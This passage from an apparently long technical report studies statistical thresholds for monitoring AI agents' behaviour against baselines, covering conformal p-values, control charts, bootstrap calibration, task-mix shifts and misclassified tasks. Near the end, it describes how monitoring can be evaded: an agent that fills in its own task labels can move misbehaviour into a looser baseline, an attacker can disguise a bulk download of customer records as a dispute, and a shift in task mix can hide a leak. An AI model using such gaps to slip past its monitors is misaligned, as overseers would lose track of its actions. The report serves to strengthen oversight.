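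The minimum p-value causes another problem when a monitor reviews sessions in batches. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of alarms that are false by comparing the kth smallest of m p-values with αk/m. If the support agent's operator reviews each day's 20 sessions with α = 10%, the procedure can flag a single session only if its p-value is at most 0.5%. With 99 baseline sessions, the lowest possible p-value is 1%, so the procedure can flag two or more of the day's sessions together but can't flag just one.

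Misbehaviour in the baseline also weakens detection. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that undetected outliers usually make p-values too large. If one of 99 baseline sessions contains extreme misbehaviour, a new session that scores lower than it cannot trigger an alarm at the 1% level.

### Sample sizes from control-chart research

Industrial statisticians have long studied the same problem, since control charts also compare new measurements with limits estimated from an initial sample. The usual advice was to collect 20 to 30 groups of five measurements. Quesenberry calculated that 30 such groups give a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, compared with 0.27% for exact limits. Charts of individual measurements are closer to a monitor that scores one session at a time. In his simulations of these charts, it took about 2,000 observations for the estimated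 limits to perform like exact ones, and he recommended using at least 300 in practice. The support agent would take 15 days to produce 300 sessions and 100 days to produce 2,000.

According to Does and colleagues, even Quesenberry's recommendation is far too low if each individual chart is to perform as intended. They cite work on charts of process variation that puts the requirement at several thousand observations instead of several hundred. Few processes can supply that many, so Does and colleagues favour wider limits.

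EWMA charts also need large baselines. Jones, Champ and Rigdon (2001), in *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated*, found that estimating the chart's parameters can substantially increase the frequency of false alarms and make the chart less sensitive to real changes. *Another look at the EWMA control chart with estimated parameters* concludes that consistent performance requires much more baseline data than earlier research recommended, especially when the smoothing constant is large.

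Control charts generally perform less predictably when their parameters are estimated from data. Zwetsloot's *Head to Head Comparative Study of Control Charts* gives this as the general conclusion of two reviews, *Effects of Parameter Estimation on Control Chart Properties* (Jensen, Jones-Farmer and colleagues, 2006) and a later one. The size of the effect depends on the chart. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) simulated a chart for short production runs, designed to average 30 inspections before a false alarm. With 25 baseline groups of five measurements, the actual average was roughly 24 to 31. The paper still recommends at least 100 groups, or 500 measurements, if the false-alarm target is strict.

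### Matching the threshold to both samples

Even a large baseline can produce a bad threshold if the monitor calibrates the threshold with the wrong sample sizes. Narayanan and Nagaraj demonstrate this in a simulation of 17 agents. Their monitor converts each run's written reasoning into an embedding. The baseline is the average, or centroid, of the embeddings from approved test runs. It requires at least 500 runs for agents in the highest risk tier (Tier 1), 200 for Tier 2 and 50 for Tier 3, and people must review at least 10% of those runs. Once an agent is in service, the monitor calculates the centroid of the agent's latest 100 runs and measures its cosine distance from the baseline.

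An agent whose distance exceeds the threshold goes to human review. The system quarantines the agent if the distance exceeds 1.5 times the threshold or if the flag remains past a deadline of 2 to 14 days.

Setting the threshold requires an estimate of how large the distance can be by chance. A common method is to split the baseline in half at random, measure the distance between the two halves' centroids, and repeat this many times. Using the 95th percentile of these distances as the threshold should give a false-alarm rate of 5%, but in the simulation it flagged about 90% of Tier 1 agents whose behaviour had not changed.

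Each half contains 250 runs, but the live comparison is between 500 runs and 100. The variance of a centroid is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so the distance expected by chance is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the halves and 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 for the live comparison. So even if the agent hasn't changed, the live distance is 50% larger on average.

A 50% difference has such a large effect because the embeddings have 128 dimensions and random differences partly average out across them. If the noise is equal in all directions, the 95th percentile for the halves is only about 21% above their mean. About 94% of live distances would exceed that percentile, which is consistent with the simulation.

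Narayanan and Nagaraj's remedy is a bootstrap that matches both sample sizes. It draws 500 runs from the baseline with replacement, separately draws 100, and records the distance between the two samples' centroids. After 1,000 repetitions, the monitor uses the 95th percentile of these distances as the threshold for Tier 1, the 99th for Tier 2 and the 90th for Tier 3. With these thresholds, all ten unchanged agents passed. The seven agents with simulated drift scored 3.3 to 8.3 times their thresholds.

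With a small baseline, the half-split method makes the opposite error.

| Baseline runs | Half split | Live comparison with 100 runs | Half-split threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.008 | 0.012 | Too tight |
| 200 | 0.020 | 0.015 | Too loose |
| 50 | 0.080 | 0.030 | Much too loose |

For one Tier 3 agent, the half-split threshold was 0.126, compared with about 0.052 from the matched bootstrap. The agent had drifted far enough for quarantine, but under the higher threshold it went only to review. The two methods would agree at 300 baseline runs, so an operator testing the half-split method at that size would not notice the problem.

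The simulation supports the argument about sample sizes, but it is weak evidence that the monitor would work on real agents. Its embeddings are independently drawn synthetic vectors, not the output of a language model, and the simulated drift was large. At the intended false-alarm rates, there was a 55% chance that all ten unchanged agents would pass, so the fact that they all passed does little to confirm those rates.

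Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that real runs may be correlated over time, which would make the threshold too tight. If the support agent's embeddings had the within-day correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, its latest 100 runs would carry as much information as about 15 independent ones. The chance distance would then be nearly six times the bootstrap estimate, even if the baseline runs were independent.

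The matched bootstrap also gives only an average over possible baselines. With 50 baseline runs, two-thirds of the expected chance distance (0.02 of 0.03) comes from error in the baseline, and that error is the same for every live window. A Tier 3 agent whose behaviour hasn't changed, but whose baseline is unrepresentative, could stay above the threshold until the review deadline passes and the system quarantines it.

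### RiskGate's simulated threshold

Marín and Chaudhary also set RiskGate's thresholds by simulation. RiskGate draws 5,000 windows from the estimated baseline distribution, each with 300 transaction outcomes or 200 tool calls. It measures each window's Kullback–Leibler divergence from that distribution and uses a high percentile of these divergences as the threshold. Because this method treats the baseline as exact, it accounts for sampling error in the window but not in the baseline.

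One of the paper's worked examples has a baseline of 70 balance checks, 20 transfers and 10 account changes. For three categories, a 200-call window and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the simulation would give a threshold of about 0.038 bits. But the simulation leaves out the baseline's sampling error, which is twice the window's because the baseline is half the size. The real divergence due to chance therefore averages three times the simulated one, and about 17% of normal windows would exceed the threshold. With 1,000 baseline operations, 1.2% would, which is still more than double the intended rate.

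The example uses a threshold of 0.085 bits, which is about what the simulation would give for ten categories instead of three. Even at that threshold, about 2% of normal windows would trigger an alarm. RiskGate's shrinkage toward a global baseline would reduce the sampling error, but it biases the baseline for agents that differ from the rest. The monitor could instead simulate a new 100-operation baseline along with each window, as the matched bootstrap does.

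RiskGate does correct for having two channels, one for transaction outcomes and one for tool calls. Because an alarm in either channel counts, two independent channels with 1% false-alarm rates would have a combined rate of nearly 2%. Marín and Chaudhary apply a Bonferroni correction, which sets each channel to 0.5% and keeps the total within 1%. This works only if each channel's actual false-alarm rate is 0.5%. If both had the 17% rate calculated above, the total could be between 17% and 34%.

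A separate RiskGate detector looks for groups of customers whose requests are blocked unusually often. Testing five groups at a 5% false-alarm rate each would give a 23% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent, so Marín and Chaudhary lower the rate to 1% per group. They don't claim a false-alarm rate for all of RiskGate's detectors combined.

### Time to the first false alarm

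RiskGate checks for drift at every operation, so the false-alarm rate per window is a poor guide to how often it interrupts normal work. A run of 2,000 tool calls contains ten separate windows of 200. If the false-alarm rate is exactly 0.5% per window, the chance of a false alarm in at least one of them is about 5%, and the checks on overlapping windows raise it further. The run length, the number of sessions or operations until the first false alarm, is a more useful measure for continuous monitoring.

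With exact three-sigma limits, a monitor runs for an average of 370 sessions before a false alarm, and the support agent has a 5% chance of one on its first day. Estimating the limits from ten sessions raises that chance to roughly 22%. Yet about one in seven monitors set this way would go 100 days without a false alarm because their thresholds are so wide, compared with only 0.4% of monitors with exact limits.

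These long runs can make the average misleading. In Quesenberry's simulations, limits from 100 observations had an average run length of 574, which looks better than the 370 for exact limits. But the standard deviation was 1,218, because a few very long runs offset many short ones. For example, suppose half of all baselines give a false-alarm rate of 2% and half give 0.05%. The average run length is (50 + 2,000)/2 = 1,025 sessions, even though half the operators get a false alarm every 50 sessions on average. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) also warns that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the average run length increases.

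A better target is the chance of a false alarm within a stated period. *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) sets its limits so that this chance is 25% over the first 1,000 samples. Very early false alarms are still more likely with smaller baselines. Smaller baselines also need wider limits, which delay detection of real changes, so the paper recommends at least 100 baseline groups of five measurements.

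A conformal alarm can be set to go off when a session scores higher than all n baseline sessions. If the baseline and the next m sessions are exchangeable and there are no ties, the highest score is equally likely to belong to any of the n+m sessions. The probability of no false alarm is the probability that it belongs to a baseline session, which is n/(n+m). With 99 baseline sessions, there is a 50% chance of a false alarm within the next 99 sessions, or about five days at 20 sessions a day. The average run length (the mean number of sessions until the first false alarm) is still infinite, because n/(n+m) falls so slowly that its sum over m diverges.

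If the support agent's operator will accept a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 600 sessions, about a month, this method needs 5,400 baseline sessions, or 270 days of data. A prediction limit can meet the same target with 20 baseline sessions if the threshold is set at about 4.8 estimated standard deviations. However, the feature must follow a normal distribution far into its tail, and 20 sessions are too few to check this.

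## When the mix of tasks changes

All the thresholds described so far assume that new sessions come from the same mix of tasks as the baseline. If the mix changes, the agent can look anomalous even though it handles each task as before, and a real change in its behaviour can go unnoticed.

### The baseline as a mixture

Let pₖ be the share of sessions that belong to task type k, and let μₖ and σₖ be the mean and standard deviation of a feature within that type. Over all sessions, the feature has

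mean μ = Σpₖμₖ

variance σ² = Σpₖσₖ² + Σpₖ(μₖ − μ)²

The sum Σpₖσₖ² is the variance within task types, and Σpₖ(μₖ − μ)² is the variance between their averages. For the support agent's call counts, which have a pooled mean μ of 6.6, these are 10 and 60.8. They add up to a total variance of 70.8, which gives the pooled standard deviation of 8.4 used earlier.

If a wave of delivery disputes raises research from 10% to 50% of sessions, the mean rises to 17 calls per session. Under the old baseline, the average of a 20-session day has a standard error of 8.4/√20 = 1.9 calls, so a typical day would lie about 5.5 standard errors above the old mean. With a limit at three standard errors, the monitor would raise an alarm on about 93% of days. Even a rise to 32% research would put a typical day at the limit.

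Scoring sessions one at a time doesn't help, because the pooled threshold flags 41% of ordinary research sessions. The agent would now cause about four false alarms a day instead of about one.

The pooled baseline also misses unusually long lookups, such as the earlier one with 12 calls. A lookup with 20 calls is 8 standard deviations above the mean for lookups but scores only 1.6 against the pooled baseline. Updating the baseline to the new mix stops the false alarms but makes long lookups even harder to detect. With 50% research tasks, the pooled standard deviation is 14.2, the threshold is about 60 calls, and the 20-call lookup scores 0.2.

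### Separating mix from behaviour

If the monitor knows each session's task type, it can split a change in the overall mean into two parts. With primes for the new values,

μ′ − μ = Σ(p′ₖ − pₖ)μₖ + Σp′ₖ(μ′ₖ − μₖ)

The mix part, Σ(p′ₖ − pₖ)μₖ, is the change expected if the agent handles each task type as it did before. The behaviour part, Σp′ₖ(μ′ₖ − μₖ), is the change within task types, weighted by the new mix. The table applies the formula to the support agent, whose baseline mean is 6.6 calls.

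| Change | Research share | Mean calls: lookup, research | Overall mean | Mix part | Behaviour part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More disputes | 50% | 4, 30 | 17.0 | +10.4 | 0 |
| More disputes, and each takes 6 more calls | 50% | 4, 36 | 20.0 | +10.4 | +3.0 |
| Fewer disputes, and every session leaks a record | 6% | 5, 31 | 6.6 | −1.0 | +1.0 |

In the last row, the leak adds one call to every session, but a smaller share of research tasks offsets the increase. A monitor that tracks only the overall mean would miss the leak.

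The split depends on whether the old or new task shares weight the behaviour part. Using the old shares instead would give the second row a mix part of 12.8 and a behaviour part of 0.6. The new shares suit a monitor better because the mix part then shows what the unchanged agent would have done with its current work.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, document a similar effect in a deployed agent that conducts job interviews. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews between March and August 2026. A stricter reviewer joined in May, and the raw scores stopped improving. The two main reviewers differed by 0.79 standard deviations when they scored the same batches. After adjusting for this difference, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent's reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations.

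Here the mix of reviewers changed rather than the mix of tasks, but the correction has the same form. It multiplies each reviewer's change in share by that reviewer's severity and sums the results. It worked because both reviewers scored interviews from the same batches, so their severity could be compared directly. A monitor likewise needs old and new sessions of the same task type to measure a change in behaviour.

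With a small baseline, the behaviour part is imprecise. If nₖ baseline sessions and mₖ new ones belong to type k, its variance for a given new mix is

Σp′ₖ²σₖ²(1/nₖ + 1/mₖ)

A warm-up of 50 sessions contains about 45 lookups and 5 research sessions. Comparing it with a day of 10 lookups and 10 research sessions gives the behaviour part a standard error of 2.2 calls, almost all of it from the research sessions. The average research session would have to change by about 13 calls for the behaviour part to reach three standard errors.

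The behaviour part can also include changes the agent didn't cause. If this month's disputes involve more records than last month's, the research average rises even though the agent works as before. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) measured the effect of changes in an agent's surroundings across 20 models and 18 simulated environments. Agents averaged 10.72 rounds of tool use per task before a change, 12.70 on the first task it affected and 11.21 by the fourth. An 18% jump that mostly fades within four tasks may be ordinary adaptation.

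### How fast workloads change

The largest set of usage figures comes from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's study of its own agent Codex, which began as a coding tool. A language model estimated how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of sampled users on personal plans who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026.

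People who send more requests are more likely to send at least one long one, so the rise could partly reflect heavier use. If requests were independent and the mix had stayed the same, each user would have had to send about 14 times as many requests to account for the whole increase. The user base also grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, so the later figures cover many people who were not in the earlier ones.

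Working patterns changed quickly too. The share of weekly Codex users who invoked a skill, a reusable set of instructions for a task, rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. Within OpenAI, the share of AI output that departments such as legal and recruiting produced through Codex rose from about 20% in early April to 75% within a month. Johnston and colleagues note that this rise coincided with training sessions and a company-wide push to adopt the tool, and that OpenAI is not a typical organisation. A monitor for an agent shared by a whole company could encounter new kinds of work just as suddenly.

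The tools available to agents have also changed. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of 177,436 tools that connect agents to other software. Over 16 months, tools that can change something, rather than only read it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Download counts don't measure how often agents use a tool, but an agent that gains the ability to make changes will produce sessions unlike those in its baseline.

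The direction of change is hard to predict. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) studied chatbots, which are simpler than agents. Messages per conversation rose about 1.5-fold on Bing Copilot but fell slightly in WildChat, another collection of conversations. Information gathering fell from 22.7% to 11.3% of WildChat use. All of these figures describe populations of users or tools, and none tracks how a single agent's task mix changes from its first day.

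A record of software updates would not reveal all such changes. Zhang and Esposito found that the interviewing agent's reliability changed materially between logged updates. They estimate that an evaluation becomes uninformative after about five weeks, when its uncertainty is as large as the biggest change they observed across an update. The estimate is imprecise and rests on a few abrupt shifts. If it also applied to behavioural baselines, a four-week warm-up would leave little time to use the baseline.

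### Variation between tasks and between runs

Task type explains only part of the variation in an agent's behaviour. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents built on eight models four times on each of 500 software problems and counted the tokens (units of text) that the models read and wrote. The problem that used the most tokens averaged about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. Across runs on the same problem, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest.

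If token use follows a log-normal distribution, a twofold range over four runs implies a standard deviation of roughly a third on the log scale. A threshold three standard deviations above the centre would then be about 2.7 times the typical use. So even a monitor with a perfect baseline for that problem would miss an agent that doubled its token use.

*TokenCast* (2026) repeated 48 tasks 8 or 16 times each with agents built on GPT-5.4, and also found wide variation on all four benchmarks. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) ran each of 27 coding tasks ten times on a tidier version of the code and ten times on a messier one, and notes that a 10% difference on a single task may be noise. With the log-scale spread estimated above, the standard error of such a comparison would be about 15%.

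The spread also depends on the task. Bai and colleagues found that token use varied more from run to run on problems with higher average token use. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, agents made an average of 1.9 tool calls on easy tasks (standard deviation 0.7) and 3.0 on hard ones (standard deviation 2.4). A monitor that adjusts only the mean for each task type would therefore set thresholds too tight for hard tasks and too loose for easy ones.

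### One baseline per task type

The most direct remedy is to keep a separate baseline for each task type. The detector then compares lookups only with other lookups, so the 20-call lookup scores 8 regardless of what share of tasks are research. If every task type has the same false-alarm rate, the overall rate does not change with the mix.

Rare task types are the main difficulty with a new agent. A warm-up of 50 sessions has an 11% chance of containing two or fewer research sessions. With five research sessions, the expected number, the prediction limit described earlier is 7.25 standard deviations above the mean, or about 88 calls for typical estimates. Collecting 20 research sessions takes about 200 sessions, or ten days. Collecting 20 sessions of a task that makes up 1% of the work would take 100 days.

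When some task types have less reliable baselines than others, the overall false-alarm rate again depends on the mix of tasks. With plain three-sigma limits, the average false-alarm rate is about 0.5% for lookups, whose baseline comes from 45 sessions, and 5.2% for research, whose baseline comes from five. At the original mix, the overall rate is about 1%. If research rises to half of the work, the overall rate rises to 2.9%, because more sessions are scored against the less reliable baseline. Prediction limits avoid this increase, but they make the monitor less sensitive to anomalies in research.

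Shrinkage can improve the estimates for rare task types if they are shrunk toward the average of similar tasks. Lookups and research differ so much that the earlier formula gives a prior strength of only about 0.2 sessions, so lookups provide almost no information about the research average. Research sessions from other support agents would make a better prior. If an agent has many related task types, such as refunds in different countries, its baseline could also pool data across those types.

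In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) go further and propose a baseline "conditional on scenario class and accumulated state", where accumulated state means what the agent has retained from earlier work. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a planning system gives two military staffs different options for the same problem, although neither staff has made a mistake. A monitor can treat a difference as a warning only once the size of this normal variation is known.

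Richard and colleagues suggest measuring it by running the system repeatedly on the same task, with its model version, configuration, tools and starting memory held fixed. Their paper reviews 240 documented testing practices but does not test this proposal. The method is useful for a new agent because testers choose the mix of tasks. They can run 20 lookups and 20 research sessions without waiting ten days for enough disputes to arrive.

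Repeating one dispute 20 times measures only the variation between runs of that dispute. Live disputes also differ from each other, so a threshold based on the repeats would be too tight. Testers would need a range of disputes as well as repeated runs. Conditioning on memory also requires more testing, since five task types and three memory states make 15 baselines, or 300 test runs at 20 per baseline.

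Memory use can strongly affect some features. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, agents built on GPT-5.5 made 6.41 calls per task to tools that retrieve past records, compared with 0.14 for GPT-5.4. Across four models, including these two, calls to the current environment stayed between 13.07 and 13.81. Counting the two kinds of call separately would keep a change in memory use from looking like a change in what the agent does to outside systems.

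### Predicting behaviour from the task

A monitor can also use regression to predict each session's call count from features of the request, such as the number of orders it mentions. The anomaly score is the difference between the actual and predicted counts, divided by the standard deviation of such differences. The regression is fitted to all sessions together, so it needs fewer of each type than separate baselines do.

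A standard regression assumes the standard deviation around its predictions is the same for every task. For the support agent, a regression that used only the task type would estimate it at 3.2 calls, which is too high for lookups (2) and too low for research (8). A three-sigma threshold would then flag about 12% of normal research sessions. Taking logarithms of the call counts would overcorrect, because lookups vary more than research relative to their averages. The model therefore has to predict the standard deviation as well as the mean, which takes more data.

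The features also have to predict the agent's behaviour, and human judgements of difficulty do so only weakly. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a person, and found a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.32. About 7% of the problems rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour.

The agents' own forecasts of their token use were not much better. Their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and every model underestimated its use. A linear correlation of 0.39 reduces the unexplained standard deviation by only about 8%. The forecasts are also a poor basis for a security threshold because they come from the agent being monitored.

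*TokenCast* compared agents' prediction intervals for their own token use with intervals calibrated on separate runs. The calibrated intervals were wider and scored better on a measure that penalises both wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them. A new agent has few past runs to calibrate on.

### Risk-adjusted charts

Hospitals face a similar problem when they monitor surgeons. A surgeon who takes on more high-risk patients will have more deaths even if the quality of the surgery hasn't changed. Steiner, Cook and colleagues adjust for this in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (2000) by scoring each operation according to the patient's risk of death, estimated before surgery.

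Their chart tests whether the odds of death have multiplied by a factor R, for example 2. If the patient's estimated risk is p, the operation's score is

W = ln R − ln(1 − p + Rp) if the patient dies

W = −ln(1 − p + Rp) if the patient survives

The chart keeps a running total, Xₜ = max(0, Xₜ₋₁ + Wₜ), and signals when the total reaches a limit. With R = 2, a death adds 0.67 if the patient was in the lowest-risk group, but only 0.26 if the patient had a high risk score of 50. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long run of good results doesn't delay detection of a later decline.

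The same chart could track tool errors. Suppose 2% of the support agent's lookups and 20% of its research sessions contain an error, for an overall rate of 3.8%. If research rose to half of all sessions, the overall rate would be 11%, and a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds from 3.8% would drift upwards. With the limit of 4.5 that Steiner and colleagues use, it would signal after roughly 115 sessions, or six days. A risk-adjusted chart would use expected error rates of 2% for lookups and 20% for research, so its total would tend to fall with either mix of tasks.

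The formula for call counts is different, but the score is still the logarithm of how much more likely the observed count is under a specified change than under normal behaviour for that task.

The chart requires a risk model before monitoring begins. According to *Debate*, an article on methods for monitoring surgery, the model can come from published research or from an earlier study in the same setting. Steiner and colleagues fitted theirs to two years of data covering 2,218 operations and 143 deaths. At an error rate of 3.8%, the support agent would need about 3,760 sessions, or 188 days, to produce 143 errors. A new agent's risk model would have to come from similar agents or from tests.

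Risk adjustment doesn't remove all the effects of a changing mix. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, calculated false-alarm rates for more than 100,000 scenarios. In some cases, a change in patient mix almost doubled the expected number of false alarms on adjusted charts. False alarms were more frequent when the average risk was lower. An operator who sets the chart's limit for one task mix should therefore check that limit against other plausible mixes.

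### Reweighting the baseline

If the new mix of tasks is known, a monitor can give more weight to the baseline sessions that resemble current work. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) shows how to do this for conformal methods. Each baseline session gets the weight p′ₖ/pₖ, the new share of its task type divided by the old share. When research rises from 10% to 50% of sessions, a research session gets a weight of 5 and a lookup gets 0.56.

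If wᵢ is the weight of baseline session i and w is the weight of the new session, the weighted p-value is

p = (w + total weight of baseline sessions that score at least as high)/(w + Σwᵢ)

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. If the weights are correct and behaviour within each task type hasn't changed, the guarantee on the false-alarm rate holds again.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits of the data. Prediction intervals designed to contain 90% of new values contained only 82.2% after the kinds of measurement changed. With the correct weights, coverage returned to 90.8%, but it varied more between splits than when nothing had changed. If every value outside its interval raised an alarm, the intended alarm rate would be 10%, and the actual rate would have been 17.8% without the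 weights and 9.2% with them.

Coverage varied more because a few heavily weighted observations dominated the result. The effective sample size is approximately (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². For the support agent's 50-session warm-up, with 45 lookups and 5 research sessions, it is 50²/138.9 = 18. The table shows other mixes and the baseline needed before a research session can trigger a 1% alarm.

| New share of research | Weight of a research session | Effective size of the 50-session baseline | Sessions needed for a 1% alarm on research |
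|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 50 | 99 |
| 20% | 2 | 45 | 198 |
| 30% | 3 | 35 | 297 |
| 50% | 5 | 18 | 495 |
| 80% | 8 | 8 | 792 |

A separate conformal baseline for research would need 99 research sessions, which means collecting about 990 sessions in total. Reweighting needs only half that total when research makes up 50% of the new mix, but it controls the false-alarm rate only across all sessions combined, not for each task type.

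Reweighting also makes masking worse. Nearly 90% of research sessions have at least 20 calls, so at the original mix a 20-call lookup has a p-value of about 0.09. Reweighting to 50% research raises it to about 0.45, so the lookup looks ordinary. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the method with two groups whose frequencies change, as the lookup and research shares do here. The method adjusts the alarm threshold for the new mix but still applies one threshold to both groups.

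The experiment on wing sections used exact weights, whereas a new agent's monitor has to estimate them. If 10 of the latest 20 sessions are research, the new share has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The old share, estimated from 5 of 50 sessions, has a standard error of 4 points. If the new share is held at 50%, varying the old share by one standard error in either direction gives a research weight between about 3.5 and 8.7.

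### When the task label is wrong

All these remedies rely on task labels, but many agents receive unlabelled free-text requests. A classifier then has to infer the task type, and even a small error rate distorts the baselines for rare types. Suppose 90 of every 100 sessions are lookups and 10 are research, and the classifier mislabels 10% of each type as the other. It labels 18 sessions as research, but 9 of them are lookups, so half of the "research" baseline consists of lookups. That baseline has a mean of 17 and a standard deviation of 14.2, the same as the pooled baseline at a 50% mix.

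Labelling errors also cause false alarms. One session in 100 is research mislabelled as a lookup, and a typical one would score 13 on a baseline built only from true lookups. At 20 sessions a day, this causes a false alarm every five days.

Johnston and colleagues checked one of their classifiers, which sorts Codex users by the kind of work they do, against the job titles of a small sample of employees. It put over 90% of engineers in the developer group and over 90% of sales staff in the general knowledge-work group. That accuracy is good enough for describing a large population but, as the example above shows, can be too low for a baseline of a rare task.

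A monitor could copy their task classifier's design, which assigns each request to a category by the outcome the user asked for rather than the tools the agent used. If a classifier used the support agent's call counts instead, it would probably label the 20-call lookup as research. The session's score would then drop from 8 to −1.25, because the misbehaviour itself would have moved the session to a baseline with a higher typical call count.

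An agent that chooses its own labels, such as one that fills in the category field on each support ticket, could do this in every session. Steiner and colleagues describe a similar weakness in surgery, where some risk factors depend on the surgeon's judgement. A surgeon who overstates these factors, knowingly or not, will always appear to perform better than predicted. The standard risk score that Steiner and colleagues use leaves them out.

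Handovers can also distort the record. In the surgical data, trainees' operations had a death rate of 2.5%, compared with 6.6% overall. Trainees handled simpler cases, and if an operation became seriously difficult, a senior surgeon took over and the hospital recorded the case under that surgeon's name. Similarly, if a support agent passes its hardest disputes to another agent, its own record will improve and the other agent's will get worse. The monitor should therefore record which agent started each session and which finished it.

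An operator can reduce these problems by having a component that the agent can't modify label each request before the agent starts work. An attacker could still mislead that component by describing a bulk download of customer records as a complicated dispute, so that the download is compared with the broad research baseline. Help Net Security notes that a security team may also need to know whose permissions an agent used. A customer's account can open only that customer's orders, however the request is worded, so permissions provide a check that doesn't depend on the label.

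### Kinds of task the baseline has never included

A new task type has no baseline, and a classifier with a fixed list of types will assign it to an existing type. Suppose a product recall brings a new kind of request that takes 12 calls. If the classifier labels these sessions as lookups, each scores 4 and raises an alarm. If it labels them as research, each scores −2.25 and passes unnoticed. A category for unrecognised tasks would at least show the operator that no existing baseline applies.

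Reweighting can't help with a task that the baseline lacks. The method of Tibshirani and colleagues requires that any kind of case in the new data could also have appeared in the old data. As a task's share of the old data approaches zero, its weight grows without limit and the p-value of a new session of that task approaches 1. The monitor would then never raise an alarm on the sessions for which it has the least baseline data.

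Regression does give a prediction for a new task, but with a wide margin if the task lies far from the baseline data. For a request with z orders, the variance of the prediction error is

σ²[1 + 1/n + (z − z̄)²/Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²]

Here zᵢ is the number of orders in baseline request i and z̄ is their average. If 20 warm-up requests averaged 2 orders and the squared deviations summed to 10, the prediction for a request with 12 orders has a standard error of 3.3 times σ. Even this figure holds only if the straight-line relationship continues well beyond the observed range, which the warm-up data can't confirm.

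Some tasks are rare enough to look new each time. A healthcare security leader quoted by Help Net Security described authorised people who use a system several times in three months and then not again for six months or a year. An agent that prepares annual accounts would have the same pattern. The operator can list such tasks in the agent's specification, so the monitor treats them as expected but still applies fixed limits to what the agent may do.

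### When the mix is the warning sign

A change in the mix can itself be evidence of an attack. If someone uses stolen customer accounts to send the support agent a stream of invented disputes, each session may look like normal research. Separate baselines, risk adjustment and reweighting would all remove the one unusual feature, the number of disputes.

The monitor should therefore track the mix of tasks separately from the behaviour within each type. At a 10% share, the support agent would average two research sessions in a day of 20. If sessions are independent, an alarm set at seven or more would go off by chance on 0.24% of days, about once in 14 months. If research rises to 50% of sessions, the alarm would go off on 94% of days. The detection rate is almost the same as for the pooled daily average, but this alarm shows that the mix has changed, so the operator knows to check who is sending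 the disputes.

The limit is less reliable for a new agent because the 10% is an estimate. Five research sessions in a warm-up of 50 are consistent with a true share of 15%, and at that share, 2.2% of days would have seven or more research sessions. Disputes also tend to arrive in clusters, which makes such days more common.

Sometimes an agent changes its own mix of tasks. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical military system that reorders its priorities as a situation develops. It might do so because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misinterpreted the commander's intent, and its observable behaviour would be the same in either case. A support agent that suddenly opens more disputes could likewise be responding to a faulty product or misreading an instruction.

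Operators can investigate by giving the current agent a sample of requests from the warm-up period and comparing its behaviour with the original sessions. The requests are the same, so a change of mix cannot explain a difference. Richard and colleagues discuss a related method called trial replay, in which the test system supplies recorded tool results in place of live ones. This also keeps the agent from issuing real refunds during the test. However, if the agent makes a call that it didn't make in the original session, there is no recorded result to return.

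## How reliable early scores have proved

Suppose a company's agents run 1,000 sessions a day and one of those sessions is harmful. A monitor detects 80% of harmful sessions and flags 1% of normal ones. On an average day it raises 0.8 true alarms and about 10 false ones, so about 7% of its alarms are true. If it flagged 5% of normal sessions instead, it would raise about 50 false alarms a day, and under 2% of its alarms would be true.

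If a share π of sessions is harmful, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are true is

dπ/[dπ + f(1−π)]

Even a monitor that caught every harmful session would raise the share of true alarms only from 7% to 9%. For half of all alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08%. A conformal alarm at that rate needs about 1,250 baseline sessions, or 62 days of the support agent's work.

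A small baseline raises the false-alarm rate. With exact three-sigma limits, the rate is 0.27%, and 23% of the alarms in this example would be true. Limits estimated from five sessions have an average false-alarm rate of 5.2%, which would reduce the share of true alarms to 1.5%.

Snowflake, a data-platform company, reviewed 610 sessions that its detector had flagged. It confirmed 21 (3.4%) and found that 561 were authorised work. The detector evaluates traces directly instead of comparing them with a learned baseline, so more baseline data would not have prevented those false alarms. The review covered only flagged sessions, so it doesn't measure how many harmful sessions the detector missed.

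### A test on people, devices and services

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, starts from the base-rate problem, citing Axelsson's *The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection* (2000). Canale therefore measures how many attacks a monitor finds before raising ten false positives a day, assuming analysts can't handle more.

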